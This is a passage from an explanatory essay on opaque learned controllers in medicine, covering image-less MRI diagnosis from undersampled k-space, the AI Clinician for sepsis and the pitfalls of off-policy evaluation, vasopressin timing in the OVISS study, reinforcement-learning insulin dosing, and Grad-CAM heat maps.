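Like the knee controller, the other systems compute a rough picture internally but don't produce a diagnostic image for a reader. The classifier in ASMR applies a learned filter to the k-space data, then an inverse Fourier transform, and passes the result to an ordinary image-recognition network. *Robustness of breast lesion segmentation under MRI undersampling* (2026) describes a similar design for outlining breast lesions, with a fixed inverse Fourier transform between a k-space stage and an image stage. These networks therefore still work with the spatial layout of the body, much as any image classifier does.

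A hospital could display the internal picture without lengthening the scan, but the picture would be of little use. With so many lines missing, it would suffer from aliasing, and Bakker and colleagues describe images with such artefacts as unusable for diagnosis. Reconstruction software could clean up the picture in a few thousandths of a second, but it would have to estimate the missing 75% to 95% of the measurements. When Ayzenberg and colleagues reconstructed images from an eighth or a sixteenth of k-space, their method scored best on measures of perceptual quality but worse on pixel-by-pixel accuracy than several competing methods. A radiologist could therefore read such an image easily and still be misled by a detail that the software had filled in.

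### How close the controllers come to a full scan

Yen and colleagues tested ASMR on eight findings in stored scans of knees, brains and prostates. For comparison, they trained an image classifier that received the complete data. With 8% of k-space (32 of the 400 lines in a knee scan), ASMR came within 2% of that classifier's AUROC on six of the eight findings. The table lists ASMR's results at 8% next to those of EMRT's fixed pattern. The slice counts are approximate because they are calculated from reported percentages.

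| Finding | Test slices with the finding | ASMR (AUROC) | EMRT (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee: injury of the anterior cruciate ligament | 225 | 0.938 | 0.885 |
| Knee: meniscus tear | 750 | 0.947 | 0.913 |
| Knee: less common abnormalities, combined | 1,050 | 0.877 | 0.811 |
| Brain: oedema (swelling) | 77 | 0.868 | 0.821 |
| Brain: enlarged ventricles | 73 | 0.906 | 0.894 |
| Brain: mass | 76 | 0.877 | 0.824 |
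| Brain: general "abnormal" category | 755 | 0.749 | 0.750 |
| Prostate: clinically significant cancer | 88 | 0.787 | 0.835 |

ASMR was clearly better than EMRT on the knee, but EMRT's AUROC was almost 0.05 higher on prostate cancer. Some of the brain results are based on fewer than 80 positive slices, and ASMR's AUROC for enlarged ventricles varied by about 0.03 between training runs.

Xu, Anvari Hamedani and colleagues (2026) describe HieraSample, the most recent of these controllers, in *Frequency-Hierarchical Active k-Space Sampling for Diagnostic MRI*. It begins with a disk of points at the centre of k-space, where the low frequencies lie, and then adds individual high-frequency points instead of whole lines. For injuries of the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee, it reached an AUROC of 0.939 with a tenth of k-space, the same as the classifier with complete data. For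 damaged cartilage, it scored 0.865 with a tenth of k-space, compared with 0.902 for the full-data classifier.

According to Bakker and colleagues, a scanner can in principle measure single points, but physical constraints usually make it more efficient to measure whole lines. Measuring a tenth of the points would therefore not make a scan ten times faster. Xu and colleagues also tested a version that adds whole lines. It scored 0.930 on ligament injuries with the same tenth of k-space, so the practical version may perform almost as well, although it also starts from the central disk.

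All of these studies compare the controller with another neural network, and matching that network means more when it is accurate. Du and colleagues' 2024 controller reached an AUROC of 0.780 for meniscus tears with 7% of k-space, while ASMR reached 0.947 with 8%. Both used scans from the public fastMRI collection, but the comparison is rough because the two teams prepared the data differently and tested on different slices. Still, a gap of 0.167 suggests that the choice of classifier and training method can matter far more than the last few lines of k-space. Any claim that a controller performs "as well as a full scan" should therefore include the full-scan figure.

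### What the picture costs

Readability would have a serious drawback if scanning for a good picture made diagnosis much worse. ASMR scored about 7 points higher than a controller trained for reconstruction on the brain scans and 2.88 points higher on the knee, but this comparison didn't test diagnosis from pictures. Yen and colleagues fed the lines chosen by the reconstruction controller to ASMR's own classifier, which was trained on random patterns of lines, rather than giving the reconstructed pictures to a radiologist or an image classifier. On the brain scans, random choice averaged only about 2 points below ASMR, which puts the reconstruction controller roughly 5 points below random choice. This may be because its pattern of lines differed from those the classifier was trained on. The experiment supports choosing lines with the diagnosis in mind, but it doesn't show that a picture made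 from the reconstruction controller's lines would be a worse basis for diagnosis.

In their 2024 study, Du and colleagues also reconstructed an image from the chosen lines and passed it to the classifier trained on full scans. This route performed slightly better than the full scans, probably because reconstruction removed some noise. The image-less controller came close to that performance but did not match it, though it did better early in the scan, when few lines were available.

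Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Sampling for MRI-based Sequential Decision Making*, found a similar pattern in detecting ligament injuries. With 10% of k-space, the image-less controller had an AUROC of 0.893 and the reconstruction route 0.840. With 30%, the scores were 0.894 and 0.893. For this task, then, the reconstruction route needed a longer scan to diagnose as accurately as the image-less controller.

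Du and colleagues also estimated scan times, assuming a common type of scan that collects four lines every two seconds. Their controller's performance levelled off after it had chosen 13 lines, which would take 16 seconds including the random lines at the start. The method that reconstructs an image levelled off after 72 lines, or 44 seconds. Collecting all 320 lines would take 160 seconds. On these assumptions, diagnosing without an image saves 28 seconds compared with using a reconstructed image and 144 seconds compared with using a complete one. A full knee examination includes several types of scan, so the total saving could be larger. However, the estimate is optimistic about the controller, because in the simulation it examined each line before choosing the next, and it would have very little time to do so with four lines arriving together.

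### Whether the scan needs to adapt to the patient

Another question is how much the reinforcement learning itself contributes. With the same classifier, ASMR's choices beat random lines (weighted towards low frequencies) by an average of 1.33 points on the knee, 2 on the brain and 2.25 on the prostate. HieraSample leaves even less for the policy to add on ligament injuries. According to its schedule, the first 5% of k-space is the central disk, the same for every patient, and at 5% the AUROC was already 0.925. (The version with whole lines starts from the same disk but scored 0.928 there, so the tests may not have followed the schedule exactly.)

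Researchers studying image quality have reached different conclusions about whether to adapt the choice of lines to each patient. Bakker and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adapting to the individual image was key to improving the choice. In the same year, Pineda and colleagues found that a controller using one order of lines for every patient did slightly better on most measures than one that adapted. They blamed difficulties in training, because an idealised controller with access to the finished image chose very different lines for different patients. In *On learning adaptive acquisition policies for undersampled multi-coil MRI reconstruction*, Bakker, Muckley and colleagues (2022) trained controllers on data from several receiver coils, which most modern scanners use. The best controllers learned to use the same pattern for every patient.

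A fixed sampling pattern is easy to inspect. A physicist can look at it before the first patient arrives, and a hospital can test exactly that pattern. If it works about as well as an adaptive controller, the hospital only has to worry about the opacity of the classifier. The 2025 study by Du and colleagues gives stronger support for adaptive controllers, because its trained policy beat an untrained one by more than 4 points in detecting ligament injuries with 10% of k-space. Even so, the evidence that diagnosis without an image needs an opaque controller is weaker than the evidence that it can work from few lines of k-space.

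### A severity score that another team could not reproduce

The 2025 controller by Du and colleagues assesses in one scan whether the ligament is injured and, if so, whether the injury is high-grade. The reward at first favours lines that help with detection, then shifts gradually towards lines that help with grading. The paper reports that, on grading, the controller had an AUROC of 0.881 with 10% of k-space, compared with 0.710 for the classifier with complete data.

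The complete data contain everything in the 10% subset, so a well-trained classifier should not do worse with them. The full-data classifier probably did worse because only 1,120 training slices showed an injured ligament, which gave it too little to learn from. On the same task, the reconstruction route had an AUROC of 0.254, well below the 0.5 expected from chance. Its classifier ranked about three-quarters of the pairs of positive and negative cases in the wrong order. Reversing its rankings would have given 0.746, so the images did carry information about severity, but the classifier, which was trained on full scans, used it in the wrong direction.

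Xu and colleagues then retrained the 2025 method from scratch on the same data split, as a baseline for HieraSample. The retrained method's results for grading ligament injuries were much lower than the published ones.

| Share of k-space | 2025 method, as Du and colleagues report it | 2025 method, as Xu and colleagues retrained it | HieraSample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.672 | 0.680 | 0.822 |
| 10% | 0.881 | 0.616 | 0.820 |
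| 25% (30% in the first column) | 0.874 | 0.686 | 0.829 |
| All data, classifier only | 0.710 | – | 0.837 |

The two versions of the 2025 method give similar results at 5%, before the controller has chosen any lines, and similar AUROCs for detecting the injury at 10% (0.893 and 0.887). They differ only when the controller starts to choose lines for grading. In the published results, 16 chosen lines raise the score by 21 points, while in the retrained version they do not raise it at all. Cartilage damage shows the same pattern with a smaller gap, with severity scores of 0.657 and 0.642 at 5% and 0.750 and 0.663 at 10%.

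The retrained controller therefore seems to have learned nothing useful about which lines help with grading. Xu and colleagues do not explain why, but they describe two mistakes that can cause such a failure. If the classifier and the controller scale their input images differently, the reward becomes noise partway through the scan, as happened in their early experiments. Converting the classifier's outputs to probabilities twice also weakens the signal it learns from. They do not say that either mistake affected the retrained baseline. They also expanded the training data by including each slice at five levels of undersampling, which may have suited their own method better. The 2025 method is sensitive to such details. Its performance dropped by 7% when Du and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the severity of 10% of the training cases, and by 35% when they stopped correcting for the rarity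 of injuries.

The published score of 0.881 may also be too high. It exceeds even the 0.837 that Xu and colleagues obtained with complete data and a much larger classifier. Du and colleagues averaged over several training runs, which makes a lucky run unlikely, whereas Xu and colleagues report a single run. But all of these figures come from the same 107 test slices with an injured ligament, 65 of them high-grade. For a sample that small, the margin of error around an AUROC of 0.82 is about ±0.08 by a standard approximation, which is too little to explain a gap of 26 points between two versions of the same method. Du and colleagues have published their code, so a third team could settle the matter. Until then, 0.881 is weak evidence that injuries can be graded better with a controller than with a full scan.

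### From stored slices to patients

No controller in these studies scanned a patient. The researchers took complete scans, hid most of the data, and let the software uncover it. *An imageless magnetic resonance framework for fast and cost-effective decision-making* (2025) also relies on simulations. A stored scan doesn't move, and its data stay the same whatever order the lines are read in. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their policy does not account for the physical limits of the scanning sequence. Most scanners also cannot yet adjust the scan after every line, although Du and colleagues cite two earlier projects that controlled a clinical scanner in real time.

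The stored data are also cleaner than a scanner's output. Both of Du's studies computed k-space from cropped images. According to *Robustness of breast lesion segmentation under MRI undersampling*, k-space computed this way lacks the noise patterns, imperfect measurement paths and traces of the receiver coils found in real measurements. Yen and colleagues merged the signals from several coils into one for the brain and prostate scans to save computing power, and Xu and colleagues also used single-coil data. Du and colleagues hope to use their method in cheap portable scanners with weak magnets, but no suitable public data exist to test it on them.

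A more basic problem is that all of the systems judge single slices, while a doctor needs a diagnosis for the whole knee. For meniscus tears, ASMR at 8% of k-space found 89.9% of the slices with a tear and correctly cleared 85.3% of those without. Of every 1,000 test slices, about 119 show a tear. The system flags about 107 of these, along with about 130 slices that show no tear. A knee in this collection has about 36 slices, so a healthy one would have about five false alarms on average. The developers would need a rule for combining the slice results into one diagnosis, and the performance of that rule is unknown. The system did worse on prostate scans, clearing only about half of the slices without cancer. The brain figures are unusable because most of the sensitivities and specificities in that table repeat those in the knee table and contradict the accuracy figures beside them.

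Counting slices also makes the test sets look larger than they are. Xu and colleagues' 1,841 test slices come from roughly 50 knees, and only 107 of them show a ligament injury. If the slices were independent, the margin of error around the headline figure of 0.939 would be about ±0.03, but neighbouring slices of one knee resemble each other, so the true margin is wider.

Classifiers with similar AUROCs can differ in ways that matter to patients. In detecting ligament injuries, the 2025 controller with 10% of k-space had an AUROC only one point below that of the full-data classifier. Yet it missed an average of 11.6 of the 65 high-grade injuries, compared with 7 for the full data. Du and colleagues call this a modest increase and weigh it against the benefits of a faster scan, such as greater comfort and less blurring from movement. Those benefits do not make up for the harm to a patient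 whose torn ligament goes untreated. Scanning for longer did not solve the problem, since the controller missed 13.8 high-grade injuries with 30% of k-space.

Finally, the systems learned from labels that people made by reading images. Experts labeled the knee and brain data by marking abnormalities on full images. In the prostate data, "clinically significant cancer" means that a radiologist rated a lesion 3 or higher on a standard five-point scale, not that a biopsy confirmed it. A perfect AUROC would therefore mean perfect agreement with human readers, including their mistakes. Image-less diagnosis also still requires readable scans, because developers who wanted to add a disease, adapt the system to a new scanner or check whether it still worked would have to collect complete scans and ask someone to read them.

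### What a doctor loses without the image

An image lets a radiologist notice things nobody was looking for, such as a bone tumour in someone scanned for a torn meniscus. A controller checks for a fixed list of findings and collects the lines that help detect them. ASMR's broad "abnormal" categories come closest to testing for unexpected findings, but even a correct "abnormal" result would not tell the doctor what was wrong. These categories also had the lowest AUROC for both the knee and the brain. For the brain it was 0.749, compared with 0.868 or more for the three named conditions.

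Second opinions become difficult too. A radiologist who doubts "tear, 83%" can normally open the scan or show it to a colleague. With an image-less system, she could run the same k-space lines through another model, but if the two disagreed, she would have no way to decide between them. The same problem arises months later if the pain returns and a doctor wants to know whether the damage was already visible, or if a court asks whether someone overlooked it. A hospital can store the k-space data, but nobody can recover lines that the scanner never measured.

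Treatment may also require an image. A surgeon planning a meniscus repair wants to know where the tear runs, how long it is and whether the neighbouring cartilage is sound. The controllers output only a yes or no for each slice and, at most, a grade. Most patients headed for surgery would therefore still need an ordinary scan, so the short scan would save time mainly for patients who are sent home after it.

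Du and colleagues accept much of this. They present their method as a tool for portable scanners at accident sites, in outpatient care and in other places that need immediate decisions, and say that it should not replace general diagnostic MRI. An image-less scan could serve as a first check, with patients who test positive going on to a complete scan, perhaps before they leave the scanner. A false positive would then take up some of the patient's time, but a radiologist could correct it from the images, whereas a patient with a false negative would go home with no image for anyone to check.

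## Patient data and trials of learned treatment controllers

London would accept an unexplained system if thorough testing showed that it works on patients. Tests on simulated MRI scans cannot show this. Researchers have gone beyond simulation with controllers that choose treatments, evaluating some on hospital records and, in diabetes, trying a few on patients.

### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described the best-known of these controllers in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). In sepsis, an infection causes organs to fail. Doctors keep up the patient's blood pressure with fluid given through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much fluid can build up in the tissues and damage organs, and doctors vary widely in how they balance the two treatments.

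The AI Clinician learned from the records of 17,083 patients in Boston intensive care units, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the system from its public code and describe its parts in *Trajectory Inspection*. The software divides each patient's stay into at most 20 blocks of four hours and describes each block with 47 variables, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and ventilator settings. The k-means clustering algorithm then sorts the blocks into 750 states, each a group of blocks with similar values.

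The controller chooses among 25 actions in every state. Each action pairs a fluid dose with a vasopressor dose, and each dose is either zero or one of four levels. The controller receives a reward only at the end, +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

The software uses the records to estimate how often patients in each state moved to every other state after each action. It then improves the policy through policy iteration, which calculates the value of every state under the current policy, switches each state to the action with the best expected result, and repeats both steps until no switch helps.

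The finished policy is a table with one recommended action for each of the 750 states. It contains no neural network, and a doctor could look up any entry, as with the eight-row table for dofetilide. But each state is an average of dozens of numbers and has no clinical name, and the recommended dose depends on estimates of how patients move among all the other states. To show what drove the policy, Komorowski's team trained one model to predict when doctors gave a drug and another to predict when the AI Clinician recommended it, then compared the most important variables in each. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues agreed in a 2019 reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that this comparison doesn't explain the recommendation for an individual patient.

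### Judging a policy that nobody followed

Komorowski's team did not treat anyone with the AI Clinician. They estimated its value by off-policy evaluation, which uses records of decisions that other people made. The idea is to find patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done, and see how those patients fared. A common version, weighted importance sampling, gives each patient *n* a weight:

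wₙ = product over all decisions of [π_new(action | state) ÷ π_doctors(action | state)]

estimated value = (sum of wₙ × Rₙ) ÷ (sum of wₙ)

Here Rₙ is the patient's total reward. For each action the patient received, π_new is the probability that the new policy would choose it in that state, and π_doctors is the probability that doctors chose it. A fixed policy always picks the same action in a given state, so π_new is 1 if the doctor did the same and 0 otherwise. A single mismatch makes the product 0 and removes the patient from the estimate.

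Suppose three patients had two decisions each, and their doctors matched the policy both times. Two of them received actions that doctors choose half the time in those states, so each has a weight of 2 × 2 = 4. The third received two actions that doctors choose only 10% of the time, for a weight of 10 × 10 = 100. Survival scores +100 and death scores −100. If the first two survived and the third died, the estimate is (400 + 400 − 10,000) ÷ 108, or about −85. If the third had also survived, the estimate would be +100, so the third patient's outcome almost determines the result.

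An unweighted version divides by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights. Its estimates are right on average, but Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found that unweighted methods gave estimates many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. The weighted version's estimates always stay within that range but are somewhat biased.

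A more serious problem is that few patients' treatment matches the policy. Suppose doctors agree with a fixed policy half the time, independently at each of ten decisions. Only (1/2)¹⁰ of patients, or 1 in 1,024, are then treated according to the policy throughout, so 17,000 records contain about 17 informative patients. If 22.5% of patients treated this way would die, a death rate measured on 17 of them has a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points, which is wide enough to hide a large benefit or harm.

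The number of usable records depends heavily on how closely the policy follows existing practice and how many decisions it makes. The table shows how many of 17,000 patients would be expected to have treatment that matches the policy at every decision, again assuming independent decisions.

| Doctors agree with the policy | 5 decisions | 10 decisions | 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 531 | 17 | fewer than 1 |
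| 70% of the time | 2,857 | 480 | 14 |
| 90% of the time | 10,038 | 5,928 | 2,067 |

Gottesman's team, which included three of the AI Clinician's developers, measured the actual loss of data on a similar set of sepsis records. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had treatment that matched a learned policy throughout. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour blocks compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

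In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues note that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors took the AI Clinician's preferred action more than 5% of the time. Most individual recommendations therefore have precedents, but the estimate depends on whole sequences of actions. Even if doctors chose the recommended action 30% of the time, they would match it ten times in a row for about one patient in 170,000.

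Evaluators can discard fewer patient records if the policy they test assigns probability to several reasonable actions. Gottesman and colleagues note that such a policy would also leave the final choice to the doctor. In their 2019 article *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, they conclude that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice and less reliable for discovering new treatments.

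This weakens the comparison with lithium. A psychiatrist who cannot explain how lithium works can rely on trials in which patients took it, but a doctor given an unusual sepsis recommendation may have only an estimate based on a few dozen atypical patients. The doctor then has little to judge except the recommendation itself, so it is more important that it comes with something to check.

### A high score for never treating anyone

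Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) also challenged the evaluation, in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. According to Komorowski and colleagues' reply, the paper found that a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors usually scored higher than the doctors did. Gottesman's team got the same result with one of their estimators. Only patients who received neither treatment match that policy, and doctors leave patients untreated when they are not very ill, so the policy scores well because its patients were less ill to begin with.

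Komorowski and colleagues accept this explanation but deny that it applies to the AI Clinician. If the estimate simply favoured healthy patients, they argue, the learned policy would mostly recommend no treatment. On average, however, it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. They also object that Jeter's team used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

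The reply shows that the AI Clinician is not equivalent to the never-treat policy. But the estimator can still rank an obviously dangerous policy above doctors, so a high score doesn't establish that a policy is good. People recognised the never-treat policy as dangerous because they could read it. The same flaw would be much harder to spot if it were spread across a few dozen of a policy's 750 states.

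The underlying difficulty is confounding, which occurs when something affects both the treatment and the outcome. Very sick patients receive more treatment and die more often, so treatment can look harmful. Gottesman and colleagues found that standard RL software tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, and the software had no data to show that leaving them untreated would be worse.

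Analysts can adjust for a confounder if the records contain it, but no statistical test can confirm that the records contain every confounder. The way the data are represented can also change the recommendations. When Gottesman's team grouped the same patients into 100 clusters five times, changing only the random starting point, later policies agreed with the first on just 26% of recommendations. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%. The team recommends asking clinicians whether the states make sense and describes interpretability as a fallback where quantitative evaluation is inconclusive. As in the asthma case, the model's developers and reviewers most need to read it, before any patient is involved.

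### Checking simulated patients against their notes

Ji and colleagues tested whether clinicians could find such faults. The team looked for states in which the rebuilt AI Clinician recommended much more aggressive treatment than doctors gave, and for patients for whom it predicted surprisingly good outcomes. For each selected patient, they used the learned model to simulate the hospital stay under its own policy, then compared the result with the real record and the doctors' notes.

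One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery, and her doctors had almost stopped her fluid and vasopressors. Her state, in which nearly all measurements were normal, occurred 632 times in the training data. Doctors most often responded to it with about 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor, which they chose 161 times. The learned policy recommended 848 ml and a substantial vasopressor dose, a combination doctors had chosen only six times. Her notes already mentioned fluid in her lungs, which this treatment would probably have made worse.

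In two of the five simulated stays for one patient, the model predicted that she would leave intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors. In reality, staff wean patients off these drugs and monitor them before discharge. Another patient died of respiratory failure, probably from a combination of pneumonia, chronic lung disease and lung cancer, but every simulated stay that started from his initial state ended in survival. Ji and colleagues traced some of the faults to how the original code prepared the data, which biased the model towards discharge.

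Komorowski and colleagues had also tested their model by simulating 2.5 million stays under the doctors' policy. It predicted a death rate of 22.47%, very close to the actual 22.5%. However, that test covered the treatments doctors usually give, for which data are plentiful. A model can match the average for ordinary care and still be wrong about the rare actions that a new policy prefers.

Komorowski and colleagues reject "proof-by-example", and Ji's team deliberately chose extreme cases, but the team also checked the patterns across the whole data set. Single cases also matter because a doctor at the bedside has to deal with one at a time. The team's method translates the outcomes expected under the policy into a predicted course of blood pressure, drug doses and discharge, which an intensive care doctor can read without following the computation.

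### When to start vasopressin

A controller that makes a narrower decision is easier to evaluate. In the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a controller to decide only when to add vasopressin for patients in septic shock who are already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the controller either recommends starting vasopressin or doesn't. It learned from data on 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, and the main validation used records of 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals.

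The reward combines in-hospital survival with blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, an organ failure score and lactate level, which tends to rise when tissues lack oxygen. The controller would have started vasopressin in 87% of the validation patients, whereas their doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started vasopressin at a lower median norepinephrine dose, 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37.

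Patients had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital when their doctors' hourly decisions agreed with the controller (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Weighted importance sampling also gave the controller an estimated advantage of 31 points of reward (15 to 52). But in the 628 held-out patients from the California hospitals, the estimated advantage was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129, which is compatible with harm.

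This is better evidence than the AI Clinician had, because it comes from many hospitals and concerns one yes-or-no decision. However, among 2,362 patients for whom the controller recommended vasopressin and doctors gave it, only 338 (14%) received it in the hour the controller would have chosen.

The association with survival also depends on design choices with no obvious right answer. It was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps, or when they gave every part of the reward equal weight. They calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it raised both the chance of following the rule and the chance of dying by just over 45%. Their data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control.

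Randomised trials of vasopressin and related drugs found only low-certainty evidence of fewer deaths (relative risk 0.95, 0.87 to 1.04), according to *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians reading AI studies. The guide therefore considers the benefit in OVISS larger than expected, but allows that the right timing might matter. The intensive care doctor Natalie Achamallah, quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, says that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning decides better than clinicians. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves want randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

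Doctors can understand the advice from OVISS to start vasopressin earlier and in more patients without understanding the controller, and researchers can test it directly. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a randomised trial that compares starting vasopressin when the norepinephrine-equivalent dose reaches 0.1 with starting at 0.4. The controller recommended starting at a median dose of 0.20, which is between those thresholds, while doctors started at a median of 0.37, close to the higher one. A benefit from the lower threshold would support earlier treatment, but it wouldn't show that patients need a learned controller to time it.

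OVISS doesn't settle that question either. Kalimouttou and colleagues compared the controller with three simple rules, which were associated with more deaths than the doctors' actual decisions. The rules started vasopressin when lactate exceeded 4 mmol/L, when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7, or when blood pressure was still low more than 12 hours after shock began. All three start the drug when patients are sicker, or have been in shock longer, than patients typically were when their doctors started it. A fairer comparison would be a simple rule that also starts vasopressin early.

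### Insulin doses that patients received

Learned controllers have been used with diabetes patients. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, built a system that recommends insulin injections for people in hospital with type 2 diabetes. They trained it on data from almost 120,000 days of treatment of 12,981 patients in Shanghai. Its patient model predicts how glucose will respond to treatment, and its policy model learns by trying doses on the patient model. The policy model is also rewarded for imitating doctors, to keep its recommendations within a reasonable range.

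Before the trial, 15 doctors and the system each proposed doses for 40 past patients, and an expert panel set the reference doses. The system's doses differed from the panel's by an average of 1.18 units of insulin. Junior doctors' doses differed by 1.46 units, those of doctors with four to seven years' experience by 1.27 and senior doctors' by 0.95. This comparison is a sensible check before a trial, but it measures agreement with experts and so can't show that the system is better than the experts.

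Wang and colleagues then used the system to guide treatment for 16 patients over five days. Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L between the first and last 24 hours. Time in the target range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while time below the range hardly changed, at 1.2% and 1.3%. No patient had a severe episode of low glucose.

The trial had no control group. The patients had entered hospital to improve their glucose control, and they would probably have improved somewhat with ordinary care. Doctors reviewed every recommendation and adopted 90.2% of them, so the results apply to the system under supervision. If the rejected recommendations included dangerous doses, the system could have done much worse without supervision. The trial shows that supervised use is feasible, but not that the system controls glucose better than doctors do.

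In the hospital records, Wang and colleagues also found that glucose control was better when the dose a patient received was close to the system's recommendation. Gottesman's team had warned against this kind of evidence. In their sepsis records, death rates were also lowest when doses were close to those of a random policy or a policy of never treating anyone. Patients who receive unusually large doses tend to be sicker, so almost any policy of modest doses will look good.

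### Automatic insulin pumps are usually something else

Many automatic insulin pumps use conventional control algorithms, such as model predictive control, so their success does not show that reinforcement learning already works in a closed loop. In model predictive control, engineers write equations for how insulin and food affect glucose. The controller uses them to predict glucose over the next few hours for different doses, picks the dose with the best predicted result, delivers the first part of it and recalculates after the next sensor reading. An engineer can inspect both the equations and the predicted curve.

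*Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* reports a randomised crossover trial of such a controller. The 36 adults with type 1 diabetes spent 12 days using the controller and 12 days using a pump and glucose sensor without automatic control, living at home without remote monitoring. The controller raised the median time in the target range from 61% to 69% and reduced time below 3.9 mmol/L from 3.5% to 1.6%. This is stronger evidence than the reinforcement-learning trial provides, but it supports a conventional algorithm.

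AIDANET, a fully automatic insulin system, uses a neural network in place of model predictive control. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a pilot trial by Pryor and colleagues in which six adults with type 1 diabetes used AIDANET for one week and their usual commercial system for another, in random order. Average glucose was 161 mg/dL with AIDANET and 168 mg/dL with the usual system (about 9.0 and 9.3 mmol/L), even though AIDANET users did not have to announce their meals. With only six people, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

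AIDANET's network is opaque, but it closely reproduces the doses of the original algorithm. In a check on past data, 99% of its small automatic doses were within about 0.03 units of the original's, and the two did not differ when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. Engineers can compare the network with the original on any number of cases, including dangerous ones they invent. A policy discovered by reinforcement learning has no such reference, because it is meant to improve on existing decisions.

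None of these studies randomly assigned patients to a reinforcement-learning controller or ordinary care. The evidence London asks for is therefore still missing for these controllers in sepsis and only preliminary for insulin.

### When opacity is easier to tolerate

Insulin dosing is a better candidate for opaque control than sepsis treatment, partly because feedback is fast. Gottesman and colleagues contrast sepsis, in which the outcome may come after 20 decisions, with diabetes, in which each glucose reading can count as a reward. Frequent feedback helps researchers evaluate individual doses. It also lets a nurse who cannot interpret the controller see from the patient's glucose level, within hours, that a dose was wrong.

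Fast feedback is useful only if the measurement reflects what matters to the patient. Blood pressure responds to vasopressors within half an hour, but Komorowski and colleagues cite evidence that improving short-term measurements can reduce long-term survival. They therefore chose survival at 90 days as the reward, which made the policy hard to evaluate. Glucose has a widely accepted target range and is closely connected to harm, at least when it is very low, but keeping it in range for five days is weak evidence about the complications that diabetes causes over years.

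The action's effects should also be reversible. If an insulin injection lowers a patient's glucose too far, the patient can eat sugar, provided someone notices in time. Removing excess fluid from a sepsis patient's lungs is slower and less certain. The knee controller's two tasks differ sharply in how easily mistakes can be corrected. An unhelpful line of k-space takes a fraction of a second to measure, and the scanner can measure more. But a patient wrongly told there is no tear goes home, and months may pass before anyone discovers the mistake.

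Hard dose limits also protect patients, because software can enforce them whatever the controller computes. A pump can refuse to exceed a maximum dose or stop delivering insulin when glucose is low, and an engineer can verify either rule without understanding the network. But a maximum limits only the size of a mistake. The 848 ml of fluid that the rebuilt AI Clinician recommended after bypass surgery might be reasonable for someone in septic shock, so a general maximum could have let it through. A rule that blocked it would have to depend on the patient's condition, as does a rule against giving vasopressors while blood pressure is normal, and doctors can write such rules only in terms of measurements they understand.

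## Tests of explanations added to imaging models

Developers can attach an explanation to each output of a model whose own computation is opaque. For medical images, the explanation is usually another picture. According to *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging Faces Validation Gap*, visual methods such as heat maps appear in 163 of 305 publications on post hoc explanation in cancer imaging. Since at least 2018, researchers have been testing whether such pictures reflect the models they are meant to explain.

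### How Grad-CAM draws a heat map

Selvaraju, Das and colleagues introduced one of the most widely used methods in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works on convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across an image to detect patterns. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids known as feature maps, often 14 × 14 cells in networks of that time. Each one records how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM then takes four steps:

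1. Run the image through the network and note its score for the diagnosis, *y*, before the network converts the score to a probability.
2. For every cell of every feature map, calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which *y* would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map, which gives map *k* a single weight, αₖ.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add them all together, set negative totals to zero and stretch the result over the original image.

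αₖ = (1/Z) × sum over all cells of ∂y/∂Aₖ(cell)

heat(cell) = max(0, sum over k of αₖ × Aₖ(cell))

Here Aₖ(cell) is the value of feature map *k* in that cell, and Z is the number of cells.

Other methods define importance differently. Integrated Gradients starts from a blank image, changes it gradually into the real one and adds up each pixel's gradients along the way. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how far the score drops. LIME hides many combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the resulting scores, while SHAP estimates how much each region contributes on average across different combinations. These methods can highlight different regions of the same scan. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, warns them against choosing whichever map matches their own reading, because they would then be looking for confirmation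 instead of auditing the model.

### A place without a reason

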